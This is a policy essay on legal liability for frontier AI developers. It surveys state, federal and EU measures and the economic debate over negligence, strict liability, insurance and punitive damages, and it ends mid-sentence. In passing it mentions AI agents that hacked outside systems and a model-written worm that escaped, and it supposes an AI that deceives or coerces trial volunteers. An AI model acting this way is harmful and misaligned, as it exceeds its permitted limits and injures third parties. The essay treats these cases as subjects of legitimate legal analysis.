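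California passed a second law in 2025, AB 316, that deals directly with lawsuits. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. In the case of the escaped worm, the company could still argue that no careful developer would have expected the worm to get out, but it could not escape liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own. AB 316 therefore leaves courts to judge the risk after harm has occurred, and removes one way for defendants to avoid that judgment.

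New York came closer to SB 1047. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", much like section 22603(c) of the Californian bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it, and negotiators removed the ban. The agreed version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a detailed framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The negotiators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Only the state can enforce the act, but the act does not stop anyone from suing under ordinary tort law.

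A clause that would have required someone to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release has failed in both California and New York. Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill that contained it, for reasons other than the clause, and Governor Hochul negotiated its removal from the New York bill.

### Certification in exchange for protection

In 2025 the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI developers against them. A developer that chose to be certified would in return gain protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. The government could withdraw the licence of a body that did its job badly. A rule like this, which shields a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions, is called a safe harbour.

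The exchange gives the risk judgment to people with technical knowledge. They issue the certificate before anyone knows whether an accident will happen, so hindsight bias cannot affect it. The developer also learns in advance what it has to do. The protection would not cover the escaped worm, because the company's own researchers prompted the model that wrote it and no customer had misused anything. The owner of a damaged machine could still sue.

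Critics object that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Ball's safeguard is the threat that a certifier would lose its licence. But a government agency can use that threat only if it can tell a lenient certifier from a good one, and this takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to find outside government. The other common objection is that victims could go uncompensated. If a criminal uses a certified model to disable a hospital's computers, the criminal probably cannot pay for the damage, and the developer would no longer have to.

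A milder version would replace immunity with a rebuttable presumption. The court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This may help developers less than it appears to, because the plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove a lack of care. The presumption would matter if the statute required unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if jurors were reluctant to contradict an official certificate.

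California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would have let a developer rely on its certificate when sued over personal injury or property damage. The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 appears to keep the certifiers but drop that protection. It directs the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", the private bodies that would assess AI systems. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law from 2029. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) includes litigation risk among its main points but mentions no shield for certified developers there. The firm identifies only one of the session's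 AI and privacy bills that lets private individuals sue, a measure on chatbots and children.

A certificate could still influence a Californian lawsuit. The developer would present it to the jury as evidence of care, the plaintiff would attack the certifier's methods, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it. The quality of the standards is therefore important. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws partly because national and international AI standards were still developing. Anthropic had made the same complaint about SB 1047 in 2024, but under these laws the standards come from private experts, who can revise them faster than a legislature can. OpenAI supported both laws.

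An Illinois bill would protect developers from liability without requiring certification. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, according to PPC Land. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. Quartz (2026) reports that a developer would escape liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Those harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI backed the bill.

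SB 3444 would take the question of reasonable care away from the courts when the harm is greatest. Suppose a developer has published its reports but carelessly, though not recklessly, releases a dangerous model. If ten people die, their families can sue for negligence, but if a hundred die, the bill shields the developer from those claims. A court would then use the experts' estimates only to decide whether the developer had knowingly run a serious risk, not whether its precautions were reasonable.

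Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and there is no sign that it has. Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make developers liable when their models cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The two companies thus took opposite sides on whether a published plan should excuse a developer from negligence claims.

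The federal RISE Act would protect developers for a different reason. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in June 2025 to cover errors made by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in serving their clients. A developer would be immune from civil suits over those errors if it published documentation of the model's abilities, limits and instructions and kept it up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud. The bill is based on the assumption that a trained professional can judge when to trust the tool, and it leaves that person answerable to the patient or client. This makes some sense for a misread X-ray but has little bearing on a cyberattack, in which no professional stands between the model and the victims.

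### Product liability in Congress

The most detailed federal bill is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court, alone or as a class. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. A plaintiff could win by proving that one of four failures caused the harm: careless design, careless instructions or warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous.

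To prove careless design, the plaintiff would normally have to show that, when the developer distributed the system, it could have adopted a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the system was not reasonably safe without it. "Design" includes the choice of training data, the testing and any unexpected skills that appear in the model. A plaintiff might argue, for example, that leaving certain virology papers out of the training data would have made a model much less useful to a bioterrorist. The experts would then disagree about one design choice and its effects, much as they would under the Hand formula, and could leave aside how dangerous AI is in general. But the test is hard to meet when nobody knows how to build a safer version, and the bill drops this test only for a design that is "manifestly unreasonable".

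The claim for a dangerous defect would make the developer strictly liable even if it had "exercised all possible care", though the court would still have to decide whether the danger was unreasonable. The bill applies the alternative-design test to the claim for careless design, so a plaintiff with no alternative to offer might plead a dangerous defect instead. Courts would have to decide whether to allow that.

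The bill would also help plaintiffs more than present negligence law does in several other ways. It counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so the customer in Ramakrishnan's example, defrauded by a malfunctioning sales agent, could have a claim. A developer could not use its terms of service to waive these rights. If the developer was insolvent, the company that deployed the system could have to pay instead, which would reduce the problem of judgment-proof developers. A system that broke a safety statute would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk the statute addressed. Compliance would be evidence in the developer's favour but not a complete defence. According to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm.

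State legislators have proposed stricter rules. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. The injured person would have had to show that the model's behaviour would count as negligence or an intentional wrong if a person had done the same thing. Because courts would have ignored how carefully the company had built the model, the bill would have avoided most of the argument over what precautions a developer should have taken. It does not appear to have become law.

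### Rogue agents and the autumn of 2026

By September 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their frontier models hacked outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On 29 September, Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company or user that deploys an AI agent to commit crimes. By 1 October, Hawley had introduced the bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

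Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. It generally means going ahead despite a serious risk that the defendant knew about, or that was obvious. A company that sincerely thought a danger far-fetched, and had respectable experts who agreed, might have been careless without being reckless. Under Hawley's standard, disagreement among experts would tend to protect defendants, except where a company's own staff had warned it. The standard would also give companies a reason not to ask their staff for such warnings. Whether people could still sue for ordinary negligence would depend on the bill's final wording.

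Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases against AI companies. He praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also saw a problem with criminal law, because hacking statutes often require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind.

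A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties, such as the owner of a hacked computer, never agreed to use the product and have no contract with the developer, so tort law is usually their only route to compensation.

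The Trump administration also favours liability over new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than further regulation. On 9 October the president's AI task force warned developers that it would not tolerate late disclosure of incidents or failure to remedy the harm. But legal experts told Eastland that few precedents settle who pays for the damage done by a rogue agent, or how careful a developer has to be. The administration is therefore relying on a standard of care that courts have not yet defined for these cases, and the first victims would have to pay for the lawsuits that define it.

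A group of senators has been negotiating a proposal closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were discussing a duty for developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps. The senators had published no text by mid-September.

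Under this plan, an official would assess the risk before release, and a court would review the decision. American courts tend to accept an agency's scientific predictions if the agency has explained them properly, so the official's view of the expert dispute would often be decisive. Although the plan uses the language of care, it would move the judgment about risk from the courts to the executive.

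### Which state laws Congress might override

The senators' plan would also pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. An earlier attempt at pre-emption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a court to strike it down.

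The effect of federal pre-emption on reasonable-care liability depends heavily on which state laws Congress overrides. Most American tort law is state common law, developed by courts over many decades. If Congress pre-empts only state statutes on AI, injured people can still sue for negligence, and courts will still judge after the harm whether the developer took reasonable care. If Congress also pre-empts common-law claims, the judgment about risk passes to whichever body the federal law names, or to nobody. An administration that wants to rely on existing liability law would undermine its own policy by supporting pre-emption that broad.

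The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June 2026, takes the narrower course. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would override state laws on AI model development for three years but preserve common-law remedies and product-liability claims. Large frontier developers would have to hire verification bodies licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These bodies would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, though somebody would still have to decide what level that is. Ball's proposal also uses licensed certifiers, but the draft would make them compulsory and give developers no tort protection in return, although developers would gain relief from some state rules.

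Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would also combine a federal duty of care with limited pre-emption. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes it as a move towards product liability, in which developers and deployers would have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. States could keep laws that give greater protection, so the draft might not produce the single national rulebook it is meant to create.

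None of these federal proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Europe chooses product liability

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people suing under national fault-based law, the European counterpart of negligence. If a claimant proved that a developer had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on a lack of care therefore remain under 27 different national legal systems.

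The new Product Liability Directive did pass, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems. A producer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if no one proves that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court still decides after the harm whether the risk was acceptable, but it judges the product rather than the company's conduct.

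Several presumptions partly make up for the developer's advantage over a claimant who cannot see inside the system. The court must presume a defect if the producer fails to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The producer can rebut each presumption.

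A claim can still fail because of scientific uncertainty. A producer generally escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made it impossible to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer that missed a dangerous capability would argue that no existing test could have found it, and the claimant would look for published research showing otherwise. The dispute would be about what was knowable, which a court can investigate more easily than the probability of a catastrophe.

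The directive also covers less than its American counterpart would. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. A bank that lost millions because of a rogue AI agent would have to sue for breach of contract or under national fault law.

The table sorts the main measures by who judges the risk.

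| Who judges the risk | Measure | Status, December 2026 | When | Ordinary tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | California SB 53 | In force | Before release | Unchanged |
| Developer | New York RAISE Act | Signed, due January 2027 | Before release | Unchanged |
| Developer, with courts limited to recklessness | Illinois SB 3444 | Bill | Before release | Barred for the largest harms |
| Professional user | RISE Act | Bill | At each use | Barred against developers who qualify |
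| Private verifier | California SB 813 | Signed, criteria due by 2028 | Before harm | Apparently unchanged |
| Private verifier | Great American AI Act | Draft | Before harm | Preserved |
| Federal official, then a court | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar plan | Under negotiation in September | Before release | Unsettled |
| Court | California AB 316 | In force | After harm | One defence removed |
| Court | AI LEAD Act | Bill | After harm | Kept unless they conflict |
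| Court | Hawley and Murphy bill | Bill | After harm | Unsettled |
| Court, judging the product | EU Product Liability Directive | Applies after 9 December | After harm | National fault claims remain |

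## Economic theory: judging care after harm instead of setting rules before it

Since well before the debate over AI, economists have compared courts and regulators as ways of getting firms to take precautions that are worth their cost. Compensating victims matters too, but in this analysis liability has most of its effect before anyone is hurt, because a firm that expects to pay damages for carelessness has a reason to take care.

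### Shavell's four determinants

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) is the classic account of how to choose between liability and regulation. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the choice should depend on four things: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that societies mostly choose sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to tort law and regulating major health and environmental hazards directly. A frontier model could cause either kind of harm, from a botched bank transfer to an epidemic, so AI does not clearly belong in either group.

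The best reason to rely on liability for AI is that developers know more than officials. Without developers' test results and cost estimates, an official may require a useless precaution or overlook a cheap and valuable one. Ramakrishnan describes an enormous gap in technical knowledge between the frontier companies and everyone else, including academic machine learning experts.

But a developer can know far more than an official about its own model and still not know how likely a catastrophe is. Liability also leaves each company to act on its own estimate. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this could produce something like the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. If five developers estimate the same danger differently, the one with the lowest estimate, which is also the estimate most likely to be too low, will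 spend the least on precautions and release first. A rule that applied to all five would not depend on their individual estimates.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when the possible harm is so large that a developer could not pay for it. A big developer could compensate the victims of a $500 million cyberattack, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit matters most for small, scattered harms. People who each lose a few hundred dollars may never sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that damage to elections or public debate is hard to frame as an injury that a court can compensate. A large disaster is different, because governments, insurers and journalists would all try to find the cause. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) contrasts AI with climate change. Nobody can trace a particular flood to a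 particular power station, but the extra harm from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly well known, so a tax works better than lawsuits. With AI, the risk added by one company's decision is hard to measure in advance, but the harm, if it comes, should be easier to trace.

Liability therefore works best on harms large enough for somebody to investigate and sue over but small enough for the developer to pay for. The smallest financial loss that counted as a critical harm under SB 1047 is in that range, but the disasters that experts mainly argue about are well above it.

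Liability has a modest advantage in administrative cost. Courts spend money only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to inspect every firm every year, including those that would never have hurt anyone. This can save a lot of money when the harm is rare. But there are only a handful of frontier developers. If supervising each of ten companies cost $5 million a year, the annual total would be $50 million, which is little compared with the losses at stake.

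Some of the determinants thus favor liability and others favor regulation, and economists do not generally treat the choice as exclusive. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither tool is always better and that using both is generally an improvement. A regulator with imperfect information can set a minimum that suits most firms, and the threat of liability gives a firm with an unusually dangerous product a reason to exceed it. SB 1047 had roughly this structure, with compulsory protocols and tests as the minimum and a duty of reasonable care above it.

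### The case for waiting

A legislator can argue for leaving the risk judgment to the courts because they will have more information, which is a better reason than wanting to avoid a quarrel among experts. To write a safety rule in advance, an official has to predict which dangers future models will pose, which tests will detect them and which safeguards will work. A court only has to understand one model, one decision and one accident. It can also order the company to hand over its test results and internal messages, and question the people who wrote them.

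Some facts that come out this way take little expertise to interpret. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI. According to their complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the company moved up a model's launch to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. If a jury accepted that, it could find the company careless without quantifying anything.

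Judging afterwards also lets the standard change as people learn. Polisar, in *From Individual to System Blame*, describes negligence law as a decentralised system in which people have to anticipate only the dangers they could reasonably have foreseen. Once an accident has revealed a mistake, anyone who repeats it is liable. The first developer whose model escapes through an unknown flaw in its test environment might be excused, but the next one whose model escapes through the same flaw would not be. Companies can also try different safety methods without one company's bad guess becoming an obligation for all.

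Waiting for harm before judging care works only if society can survive the first accident and learn from it. Air travel became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and people could apply the lessons to later flights. If the first serious failure of an advanced AI system killed millions of people, the lesson would come too late and would not be worth those deaths. The case for waiting is therefore stronger if many small AI accidents are likely to come before any large one, and experts disagree about whether they are.

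### The probability returns at trial

After harm has occurred, a court must still judge how likely that harm looked when the developer released the model, whether it uses the Hand formula or a looser test. The two sides' experts will argue about that likelihood in front of a jury.

The jury does have one fact that the legislature lacked, which is that the disaster happened. This is evidence that the risk was high, but how much it proves depends on which estimates are in competition. Suppose that a $300 million safeguard would have halved the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If that chance was 0.1%, the safeguard was worth $500 million and leaving it out was negligent. If the chance was only 0.05%, the safeguard was worth $250 million and the company was right to save its money. Before the disaster, a juror would have given the higher figure a 10% chance of being correct. The disaster was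 twice as likely on the higher figure as on the lower one, so by Bayes' rule the juror's confidence in the higher figure should rise to

(0.1 × 0.1%) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 0.05%) ≈ 18%

The juror should still think that the lower figure is probably right. Even averaged over the two figures, the safeguard is now worth about $295 million, slightly less than it cost, so the trillion-dollar disaster should not change this juror's verdict.

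A disaster is much better evidence when the estimates are far apart. If they were 1% and 0.01%, a disaster would be a hundred times more likely under the higher estimate, and the same juror's confidence in that estimate should rise from 10% to about 92%. In that case, a disaster would help show which camp of experts had been closer to the truth. But a court cannot learn from one rare event whether the risk was moderate or twice that, and many arguments about a particular precaution depend on differences of that size.

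Even strong evidence of this kind does not settle whether the developer was careless. Suppose respected researchers had put the risk at 0.01%, and the company had investigated properly and believed them. The disaster suggests that they were all wrong, but a company can be wrong without being negligent. Jurors are supposed to judge the company's decision as of the release date, before anyone knew the outcome. They can properly rely only on evidence of what the company knew, what it chose not to find out, and what a better test would have revealed. A trial can produce a good deal of this evidence, which is a more solid advantage of waiting than knowing that harm occurred.

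Failures that nobody could have predicted in detail are especially awkward for negligence law. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that negligence law "has no purchase" on them, because a court cannot name any reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that if a substantial risk remained after all sensible testing, releasing the system may itself have been careless, and courts can hold that a firm should not have gone ahead with something it could not do safely. Ramakrishnan seems right about the doctrine. But a court taking this approach would have to decide whether the total remaining danger, from causes nobody could specify, was too great to accept, which is the question experts disagree about most. It could not decide the case by comparing one safeguard with another.

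### When the developer cannot pay

The argument so far assumes that a developer who loses in court will pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed what happens when the possible harm exceeds the injurer's assets. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on its safety.

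Suppose the developer in the last example is worth $50 billion, and everyone agrees its model has a 0.1% chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $50 million (0.1% of $50 billion). The $300 million safeguard halves the probability of disaster. That reduces the expected harm by $500 million, so the safeguard is worth buying, but it reduces the company's expected liability by only $25 million. A company that cared only about money would leave it out, even if it accepted the worried experts' view of the danger.

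The $25 million figure applies under strict liability, where a company must pay whenever its model causes harm. Negligence gives a stronger incentive, as Shavell points out, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability altogether. If the developer could be certain that a court would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would remove the whole $50 million of expected liability. That is twice the saving under strict liability, but only a sixth of the safeguard's cost. The safeguard would start to pay for itself at assets of $300 billion under negligence and $600 billion under strict liability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth more than either figure, so the same rule might lead Google to buy the safeguard and have no effect on a smaller rival.

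Not all economists accept that negligence is better in this situation. In Shavell's model, care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, finds that if care costs money, the ranking reverses and firms take more care under strict liability. The choice of rule makes no difference for the developer above, which would skip the safeguard under both.

Ramakrishnan considers it an important argument for negligence that it gives developers a sharper incentive to take care. A developer might be able to release its model in one way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the company has less than $1 trillion, either disaster would ruin it, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the company because it chose the safer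 release. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could use this prospect to argue for better testing, but would have little to say under strict liability.

Another example from Ramakrishnan shows how limited the effect can be. A developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety regimes to guard against a disaster that would cause $200 billion in damage. Ramakrishnan gives the costs and probabilities, and the other figures follow from them.

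| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining probability | Expected harm | Expected liability if careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, so a court that weighed costs against risks would require it. The company would then choose the basic regime, the worst of the three, because complying would cost it $200 million, while the basic regime and the risk of a lawsuit would cost it $60 million on average. Ramakrishnan suggests that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but here that incentive would be too weak. If the court instead accepted the advanced regime as reasonable, the company would adopt it, because it could then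 avoid all liability for $50 million.

Ramakrishnan concludes that no form of tort liability, including negligence, can give adequate incentives against harms this large. Judges may weaken the incentives further. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes limit a company's liability for a very large harm because they consider an enormous or open-ended bill unfair.

Liability could even make a developer in trouble more reckless. Suppose the $50 billion company has already caused $80 billion of damage and expects to lose in court in three years. If it behaves prudently until then, its owners will be left with nothing. If it rushes out a poorly tested model that has a 10% chance of earning $60 billion, they have a 10% chance of paying the judgment and keeping $30 billion. If the new model causes a second disaster, they lose nothing more, because the first had already wiped out their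 stake. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan finds it especially worrying in an industry whose leading companies are already racing to build superhuman systems. A negligence rule reduces the temptation somewhat, since the company might still win the first case and would not want the jury to hear that it had kept taking risks.

Weil observes that some harms would be so disruptive that the legal system would stop functioning, leaving no court to hear a claim. Expected liability for human extinction is therefore zero, however likely extinction is and however careless the developer. The company's managers would die too, which is a powerful reason for care, but that reason does not come from tort law and would not sway a manager who thinks the danger is imaginary. Liability might still reduce the risk indirectly, because a safeguard that a company buys to avoid a billion-dollar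 lawsuit could also prevent something much worse. Weil concedes that this may not happen, since the cheapest ways to prevent ordinary accidents might do little against catastrophes.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Scholars who accept most of this analysis still disagree about how much to rely on the courts. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, that tort law should mostly fill the gap until proper regulation arrives. They would then keep it as a supplement, because liability adds to the cost of breaking safety rules, which helps when regulators struggle to detect violations, and because courts in many states are harder for the industry to capture than a single agency.

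That August, Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece and regulation should fill the gaps. Weil's main point about uncertainty is that any programme to reduce AI risk, whether it uses rules, subsidies or lawsuits, depends at least implicitly on an estimate of how large the risk is, because otherwise nobody could say whether the programme was worth its cost. A regulator has to make that estimate early and with little evidence, whereas a jury decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way and experts for both sides have explained what the failure reveals.

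Weil is right that regulators cannot avoid the estimate either, as the argument over SB 1047's coverage threshold showed. The comparison of a jury after the accident with an agency before it is less convincing, because agencies also learn from accidents. They can study near misses that injured nobody and so led to no lawsuit, order new tests, and immediately apply what they find to the next model, whereas a jury decides about one model, often years after its release.

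The jury's better information also arrives too late to help the manager deciding whether to release a model. Weil acknowledges that companies respond to the liability they expect, not to the damages that courts eventually award. Strict liability requires the manager to estimate only how likely the model is to do harm and how much, while a reasonable-care standard also requires predicting how a jury would judge the company's precautions after a disaster.

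This difference matters because Weil is defending strict liability, under which a court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care required. Weil also thinks that only strict liability would push developers to look for new safety methods, since reasonable care would require only well-established ones, and AI has few of those. Weil says that van der Merwe and colleagues concede this, but they actually write that negligence can also lead a company to do more than regulations demand, because a court may hold it to the standards of its industry. Industry standards are established practice too, however, so Weil's objection largely stands. Much of the case for making liability the centrepiece is therefore a case against reasonable care, the standard that SB 1047 adopted.

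To deal with companies that could not pay for a catastrophe, Weil's proposal relies on compulsory insurance and on punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, in addition to ordinary damages. Weil admits that the punitive damages would work badly if such accidents were unlikely to come before a catastrophe, but sees no strong reason to expect that.

Courts and regulators would both need experts, and independent ones may be hard to find. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges and juries could assess a developer's precautions unaided, and note that many of the leading experts have close ties to the companies. Ramakrishnan adds that former employees of the frontier companies founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing organisations. He gives two further reasons for concern, which are that many of these people probably still own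 shares and that the organisations rely on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. An injured person might struggle to find a qualified witness willing to testify. A regulator would recruit from the same small group, but it could forbid its staff to hold shares and, with the right powers, could examine models without the companies' permission. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) treats both courts and regulators as fallible, so the best mixture of the two depends partly on how competent each is. There is not yet enough experience of either in frontier AI to measure their competence.

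Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024, four months after the article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the country should build on tort law and that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In a 2026 article, Ramakrishnan withdrew that advice because such capabilities "are now emerging", and found it increasingly hard to defend liability as the main strategy. Ramakrishnan thought the understanding of AI safety was still immature in both years, but that the models appeared more dangerous by 2026. A legislature deciding whether to wait for the courts would need at least a rough view of how dangerous the models are.

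## Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance as alternatives to a care standard

Strict liability keeps more of the expert dispute out of court than negligence does, because the jury has to judge only whether the AI system caused the harm, not whether the developer's risk was worth taking. If the company in the earlier example left out its $60 million safeguard and the cyberattack followed, it would pay for the damage whether or not the safeguard had been worth buying. Managers who think the danger far-fetched can save the $60 million and bear the loss if they are wrong.

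This works only as far as the company can pay, so Weil would combine strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI development with compulsory insurance and punitive damages. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, the insurance requirements would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and the punitive damages would address uninsurable risks.

### Which activities are abnormally dangerous

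American courts already apply strict liability to some activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A tiger's owner is liable for a bite even if the cage was good. Weil thinks courts should also apply strict liability to creating powerful AI systems that nobody understands.

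His main complaint about negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. By analogy, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for a model that criminals then used for a huge fraud, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.

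Ramakrishnan disputes this account of the law. He argues that judges overlook a driver's choice of route because most people tolerate that kind of risk from drivers, but that people do not tolerate the release of an AI system that might do something terrible. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. OpenAI defended itself against the Raine family by arguing that it had tested the model thoroughly.

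Strict liability also requires courts to make some judgments about risk. A judge must first decide whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. Under the usual modern test, it must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A judge who thinks catastrophic AI risk is science fiction will not find the first condition met. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil concedes that courts are unlikely to make this finding by default, because nobody has yet persuaded them that the risk is serious. Courts would at least face the question once for a whole class of systems rather than in every case.

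Existing doctrine poses other obstacles to strict liability. Courts have refused to treat selling guns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from what buyers do with them, and a judge could take the same view of a model that a terrorist misuses. The condition that the activity not be in common use also becomes harder to meet as more companies build models with dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan also asks which models would count as abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid on its own presumably would, but it is less clear whether the category should include one that finds flaws in sophisticated software, or only in simple software. He argues that the sensible way to draw the line is by how much harm each capability is likely to do, which is the kind of judgment negligence law already makes more openly. A legislature could draw the line itself, but it would then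 face the same dispute California had over which models SB 1047 should cover.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's usual example of a near miss is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but a system willing to deceive people might have done something far worse, and its developers could not have been confident that it would fail so mildly. Weil would make the company pay for that larger risk as well, because after a worse failure there might be no court, plaintiff or solvent company left.

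*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, an article by Weil, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive award:

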